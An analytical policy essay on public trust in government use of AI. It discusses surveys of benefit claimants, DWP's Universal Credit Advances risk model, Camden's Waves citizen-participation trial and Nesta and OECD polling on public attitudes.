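In three surveys, researchers in Berlin and Toulouse asked more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK to make a choice that benefit claimants might face. They could wait, for example, eight weeks for a human official's decision, or get a faster one from AI with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits. The researchers aimed for half of the British sample to be on Universal Credit, so that they could properly compare claimants with non-claimants.

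The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) found that many people accepted a little less accuracy in return for speed, but benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI than others. Telling people they could appeal to a human helped only slightly. Many British participants preferred a human official even if the AI was just as fast and accurate.

The researchers also asked each group to guess what the other would choose. Non-claimants overestimated how far claimants would trust AI, even when they could earn a bonus for guessing well. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), an early version of the research, reports that claimants made no such error about non-claimants. So a minister who relies on a general opinion poll will probably think claimants are happier with AI than they are, and well-meaning people who speak for claimants may make the same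 mistake.

These choices were hypothetical, though, and someone with no money for food this week might value speed more than a survey can capture. The surveys also found that people who objected more to AI in welfare trusted the government less. People who already distrust the government have good reason to distrust its software, so this does not show that AI lowers trust.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a study from Munich, comes closer to testing cause and effect with an experiment on about 1,200 UK citizens. Some participants read about a government run by people, and others about one that used AI for routine tasks with clear benefits. The remaining groups read about the risk that citizens could not assess AI's decisions, that they could not contest them, or that government would come to depend on AI. Reading about the benefits raised trust moderately, with an effect of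 0.36 in the study's statistical model. Reading about any of the three risks greatly increased participants' sense of losing control, with effects between 0.84 and 0.89.

People naturally feel less in control just after reading a warning, so the experiment cannot show how they would feel after years of using such a service. But it suggests that efficiency will not protect a government's reputation once something goes wrong. The result also fits the OECD's finding that people who feel they have a say trust government more.

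### The case for automating

Before DWP had the model, every Universal Credit claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance. Honest people who needed money had to wait for a slot, travel to it and prove their circumstances. Most claimants can now avoid this. Bringing back appointments for everyone would treat claimants equally, but they would all have to wait, and most would probably not prefer that.

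Officials also make many mistakes of their own. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5bn in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Fraud and claimants' errors account for part of this, but MPs told DWP in February that it was doing too little about its staff's mistakes (Dunton, *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, 2026). Two officials may also treat the same form differently, as may one official on a bad day, whereas a fixed model gives it the same score every time.

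Unfairness is also easier to detect in a model than in officials' decisions. DWP could calculate the figure of 2.80 because the model had scored every request in the same way. To do the same for thousands of interviews, someone would have to work out what each official had been thinking. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* argues that safe, explainable AI can make government fairer and more transparent. The Advances model supports the claim about fairness better than the one about transparency, since DWP found the unfairness but still keeps most of the model's workings secret.

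The Advances model only sorts requests into high risk and the rest. A current language model might help with explanations, because it could read the whole claim and write out reasons for its decision. But those reasons are not always what produced the decision, so a claimant could get a clear explanation that is wrong. A faulty model can also repeat its mistake on claims across the country, while a prejudiced official can only harm the people whose claims she handles.

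### Whether local control would help

DWP has committed to gross savings of £14.6bn from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. A manager who must contribute to that total has a reason to send more claims for review, and less reason to worry about honest people who lose a day or a night's sleep over a review. Curtis describes this kind of pressure, and better software would not remove it.

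Patrick Diamond and Vijay Luthra, writing in Civil Service World's *Industry 5.0*, fear that AI will strengthen central government further. Whitehall could own the systems that score risk, leaving local leaders to operate algorithms they had no part in designing. Diamond and Luthra want local areas to be able to adapt AI and, most importantly, to switch it off when it does harm.

Amsterdam shows both the value of that power and its limits. The city piloted its own system, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications for risk and sent the riskiest to staff for investigation. According to the Max Planck Society, it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. Local control did not prevent this, although the city suspended the system in 2025 after criticism. DWP has its faults, but it hides the score from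 its reviewers and has enough cases to measure differences between groups. A small English council that bought a similar model would struggle to measure those differences, because it might flag only a few dozen people a year.

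## The conditions for legitimate use of AI

Software can treat people unfairly whether Whitehall or a city council runs it. Whether citizens accept its use depends on legitimacy, their belief that an institution has the right to make decisions, even ones that go against them. In her Guardian essay *Artificial intelligence is powering politics*, Curtis argues that generative AI, which writes text and holds conversations, could involve citizens directly in government decisions. She does not expect this to happen while developers have only financial incentives. She thinks AI will probably corrupt democracy unless some rule makes democracy an explicit aim.

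Her argument is plausible for companies. A firm that earns money when people keep using its product has no particular reason to help a council hear from residents who rarely speak up. But public bodies have financial incentives too. DWP's savings target, for example, gives it a reason to check more claims. A rule for developers would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### What Demos asks for

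Most of Demos's conditions come from texts about policy in general and apply to AI by extension. The Guardian essay supplies one, a public purpose. The *Citizens' White Paper*, by Levin, Curtis and colleagues, adds several more. Government should involve the people affected by a policy while still designing it, tell them beforehand how much influence they will have, and be able to act on what they say. Elected politicians should keep the final decision on national policy, and an independent body should set standards for the process. Curtis's Prospect essay adds local scrutiny of new services by citizens' assemblies.

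The White Paper's nine recommendations leave out two things that the Advances model needs: a requirement that DWP tell the woman of 58 that software may have picked out her request, and a way for her to dispute it. This is not a serious fault in a paper about making policy. But a department could follow all nine and still treat her as DWP does now, because a panel that approves a model's purpose cannot catch a mistake in one person's case.

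Jeni Tennison argues for openness in Connected by Data's *AI and trust in relational public services* (2026). She had complained to a conference that advertised her as a speaker without asking her. The reply took responsibility and answered her questions, but she recognised the phrasing as AI's and lost trust in the organisers. But when she booked an eye appointment on WhatsApp, she hardly minded whether she was talking to a chatbot. Tennison cites experiments in which people rated AI-written replies as better and more effective at making them feel heard, but generally chose to receive a worse message from a human.

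If that holds for public services, hidden AI would do the most harm in the relationship-based services Demos wants. A key worker in Gateshead who secretly let software write her messages could lose trust that took months to build. Labelling the messages would be honest, but the recipient might value them less. She would probably do better to write them herself and use AI for the records.

Being open about the Advances model would take little effort. Departments already write records for the government's public register under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, but a claimant is unlikely to look there, and DWP's record is incomplete. DWP could add a standard sentence to every letter about an advance, saying that software selects some requests for checking. Because every letter would carry the same sentence, it would not reveal which requests the model had flagged, and officials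 could go on reviewing them without knowing the score.

### How citizens would take part

Levin and colleagues published their plan in July 2024, just after Labour took office. It would start with a standing pool of 2,500 people, chosen at random to match the make-up of the population. Officials would draw a panel of 100 from the pool for each of the government's five "missions", its main long-term goals. Each panel would refine the priorities within its mission and work through the trade-offs. Departments could use the same pool for their own policies, and a central hub would help officials new to this.

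Later steps would make participation harder to avoid. Before a bill could go to Parliament, the team drafting it would have to show a cabinet committee how it had involved the public, or explain why it had not. Once a law was in force, a group of citizens could tell MPs how it was working in practice.

Before DWP trained the Advances model, a panel could usefully have considered how many honest people the state may delay to catch one fraudster. Data scientists can calculate this trade-off, but they have no special authority to decide it. The panel would need many claimants, since other people misjudge how claimants feel about AI. The White Paper allows for this, because a panel's participants can be a representative group of the people a policy directly affects.

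The obvious objection is the cost. Levin and colleagues estimate that all nine recommendations would cost £21.9m to £31.2m in the first year. They would take the money from consultation budgets and, where necessary, from research budgets. Civil departments spent £533m on research for policy alone in 2022. They compare the cost with the £1.5bn green homes grant, which the previous government scrapped after six months because few people used it. They think talking to the public and to suppliers first could have prevented that failure. They may be right, but ministers would also have had to act on what they heard. The cost should also be in proportion to the decision. The Advances model saves little, so it would justify a few workshops with claimants but hardly a national assembly.

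### Waves, a cheaper version

Demos has since tried to reduce the cost with technology. Its Waves project alternates short online surveys, open to everyone in an area, with longer discussions in a small group. mySociety's *Waves* describes the aim as making participation "easier, cheaper and quicker". The trial has a budget of €1m, or about £850,000 according to Fitzrovia News' *Camden Council wants to use AI to help shape decisions* (2025). Google.org, Google's charitable arm, provided the money, which is a little awkward given Curtis's view of developers' incentives. However, the grant did not require the use of Google's technology, and the first trial used none.

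That trial took place in the London borough of Camden, on adult social care, the support people need because of age, illness or disability. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) is an unusually frank account of it. The trial had four phases:

1. In September and October 2025, over 1,200 residents wrote what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. They used Remesh, a survey platform, for 11 minutes on average.
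2. The Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lot, picked a panel of 50 from nearly 800 volunteers. Of these, 41 attended three online sessions. They heard from experts, ranked ten priorities from the survey and proposed 142 actions, or 71 without the duplicates.
3. In January and February 2026, more than 550 residents read a summary and suggested what the panel should consider next.
4. Thirty panel members returned for 12 hours of discussion. They agreed what they expected of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Each set of expectations won between 83% and 97% support.

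The software performed much worse than the residents. Remesh shows people a sample of other answers, asks whether they agree, and predicts how they would have voted on the rest. Camden did not use these predictions because it had unresolved technical queries with the supplier. PSi, an audio platform, was supposed to let small groups run their own discussions. With 71 ideas to rank, it cut each discussion to ten minutes and showed people only some of them. Camden concluded that the ranking lacked rigour. Hardly anyone used KnowMore, a generative AI tool that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents. For the last phase, Camden dropped both PSi and KnowMore and held the sessions on Zoom.

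In Demos's *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a staff member who listened to the self-run groups reports that some sat in silence at first, though they improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had opportunities to share their views, but one noticed that two people in the group hardly spoke and seemed nervous. A trained facilitator would probably have brought them into the discussion. Newer models may do this better than PSi did, but the sessions that produced Camden's main result relied on human facilitators.

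The council's delivery budget was £31,500, about £21 for each of the roughly 1,500 people who took part. But this excludes the evaluation and all staff time at Camden and Demos, which may well have cost more. Camden also advertised on bus shelters and worked through local charities. *We Care* (2026), Camden Council's report to its cabinet, credits this outreach, not the technology, with the number of people who took part. AI therefore did little to reduce the most labour-intensive part of the work.

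### Who spoke, and whether the summary was right

When it launched the trial, Camden Council (2025) promised "thousands" of residents a say. About 1,500 took part, in a borough of more than 200,000. Only 29% of those in the first phase were men. More encouragingly, 59% had never taken part in a council decision and 64% had never drawn on care, so the trial reached well beyond the residents who usually take part.

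The panel was closer to the population in age, sex and ethnicity because the Sortition Foundation selected for these characteristics. The selection could not correct for willingness to volunteer, since everyone in the draw had volunteered. By the last phase the panel was so small that the 10% who were black amounted to three people. Thirty people can work through a difficult question and explain their reasons, but their 83% is a poor estimate of what the borough thinks.

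AI can also distort what people said, and a fluent summary makes this hard to notice. Camden had some protection because staff checked PSi's automated analysis by hand, and 93% of the final panel thought the outcome fairly reflected their discussion. The check was weaker for people who answered the first survey, because the summary came out three months later and only 26% of those who responded to it had taken part in the first phase. A council could do better by publishing the original answers, with names removed, beside the summary, so that residents could see whether it included their points.

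### Whether anyone acts on the advice

In July 2026, Camden's officers asked the cabinet to "note" the panel's expectations but did not seek a formal decision. The council promised to bring participants back in the autumn to report on progress, and to use the findings in a care strategy due for approval in 2027. The council found that it already did most of what residents had suggested. Because the panel's priorities largely matched the council's own, the trial could not show what happens when residents want something the council does not. The council still prefers meetings that are at least partly in person.

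Eric Gordon has spent nearly two decades helping American local governments consult people. Gordon (2026) writes in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* that, in his experience, these governments are not inclined to act on the views they collect. The White Paper's promise of influence is meant to prevent this, but a politician can break a promise. A duty to answer each recommendation in public, with reasons for any refusal, would leave the decision with politicians but make it embarrassing for them to ignore the advice.

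The second Waves trial is a harder test than Camden. South Staffordshire Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire* asks people to help plan for around 12,000 new homes by 2045. National policy sets that requirement, so residents can influence where the homes go but not whether they are built. The council tells them this at the start, as the White Paper recommends. In the first phase, over 1,200 people cast more than 70,000 votes on nearly 400 statements, according to Perton Parish Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire*. The council scheduled the final panel discussions for October 2026. Someone who lives beside a proposed site has more to lose than anyone did in Camden, so agreement in South Staffordshire would be stronger evidence for Waves.

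Other public bodies may not want to try. For Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), Judith Townend interviewed eight civil servants and participation specialists. Most described a culture in which officials feared opening their work to public and media scrutiny, much as Gandon found. They also thought the push for AI could make public involvement more normal in the civil service. Eight people are too few to show how common either view is.

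*Work in Progress* (2026) takes a more ambitious approach. Demos published it as a guest paper by Geoff Mulgan, its founding director, and Alex Fischer of the Australian Resilient Democracy Network. They argue that democracy is sound as an idea but that many of its practices date from the nineteenth century. They draw on more than 50 innovations from over 25 countries and want governments to invest in "cognitive infrastructure" that would help democracies use collective intelligence and make better decisions.

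One form this could take is the system Mulgan (2026) describes in *Knowledge Twins*, which combines data, research, forecasts and practical know-how to help officials judge what a policy will do. It might have helped DWP to foresee who would wait longer for an advance, but it would not give those people any more say unless they could question it too. There is also a political obstacle, as Mulgan (2026) points out in *Democracy is stuck in the 19th century*, because the people who must agree to democratic reform have benefited from the old system.

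### Whether involvement earns trust

The British public needs persuading that the public sector will use AI responsibly. In a 2025 poll of 2,050 adults commissioned by Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, 40% trusted it to do so. When asked what mattered more in deciding whether to introduce an AI tool, 46% chose public support and 18% chose saving money. Just over half (52%) wanted consultation beforehand, and only 20% would leave the decision to experts.

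The poll's most alarming result is less clear. Nesta's press release reports that 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. But Peach, who directs the Nesta centre that commissioned the poll, says in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* that they thought it "dangerous or unproven". Someone who thinks a tool is unproven may accept it after a good trial, so the 41% probably includes many people who could change their minds.

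Nesta then held 18 workshops, each about three and a half hours long, in which 137 members of the public discussed Magic Notes, a tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Afterwards 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Only 29% had supported AI in social care in the poll, but that question was about AI in general, so the gap does not measure the workshops' effect. Only 13% of participants were satisfied with the current social care process, and Magic Notes is a fairly mild use of AI. A tool that scored families for risk would have been a more demanding test.

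The workshops' recommendations may be more valuable than the 74%. Nesta advised the developer to make social workers review the notes in detail. It advised councils to set rules for consent and monitor how the tool affects the people who use their services. The review would make a named professional responsible for the record, which Demos's texts do not require. But Nesta presents its process as a way to build public confidence, and a consultation with that purpose could become marketing. Participants need to be able to reject the tool, and the council needs to drop it if they do.

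International evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), the UK is among the more sceptical countries, where over 40% of people have low confidence in government use of AI. Across the OECD, 43% expect AI to tailor services better to their needs, but only 35% expect it to treat people fairly and 34% expect governments to be open about it. People thus doubt governments' conduct more than the technology's usefulness, and a department will not resolve that doubt by advertising faster services.

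The OECD also finds that people who think government would adopt the views expressed in a consultation are more likely to trust it. The difference is 2.0 percentage points for national government, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 for people who feel they have a say in politics more generally. These are associations, and people who already trust government may expect more of a consultation. Even if involvement causes trust, one well-run panel on AI would have only a small effect. The largest improvement Demos cites comes from Westminster Council's consultation on climate change, where the share who felt listened to rose from 27% to 63%, according to Levin and colleagues. Feeling listened to is easier to achieve than trust, and it may not last if nothing changes afterwards. Across the OECD, only 32% of people expect their government to adopt what people propose in a consultation.
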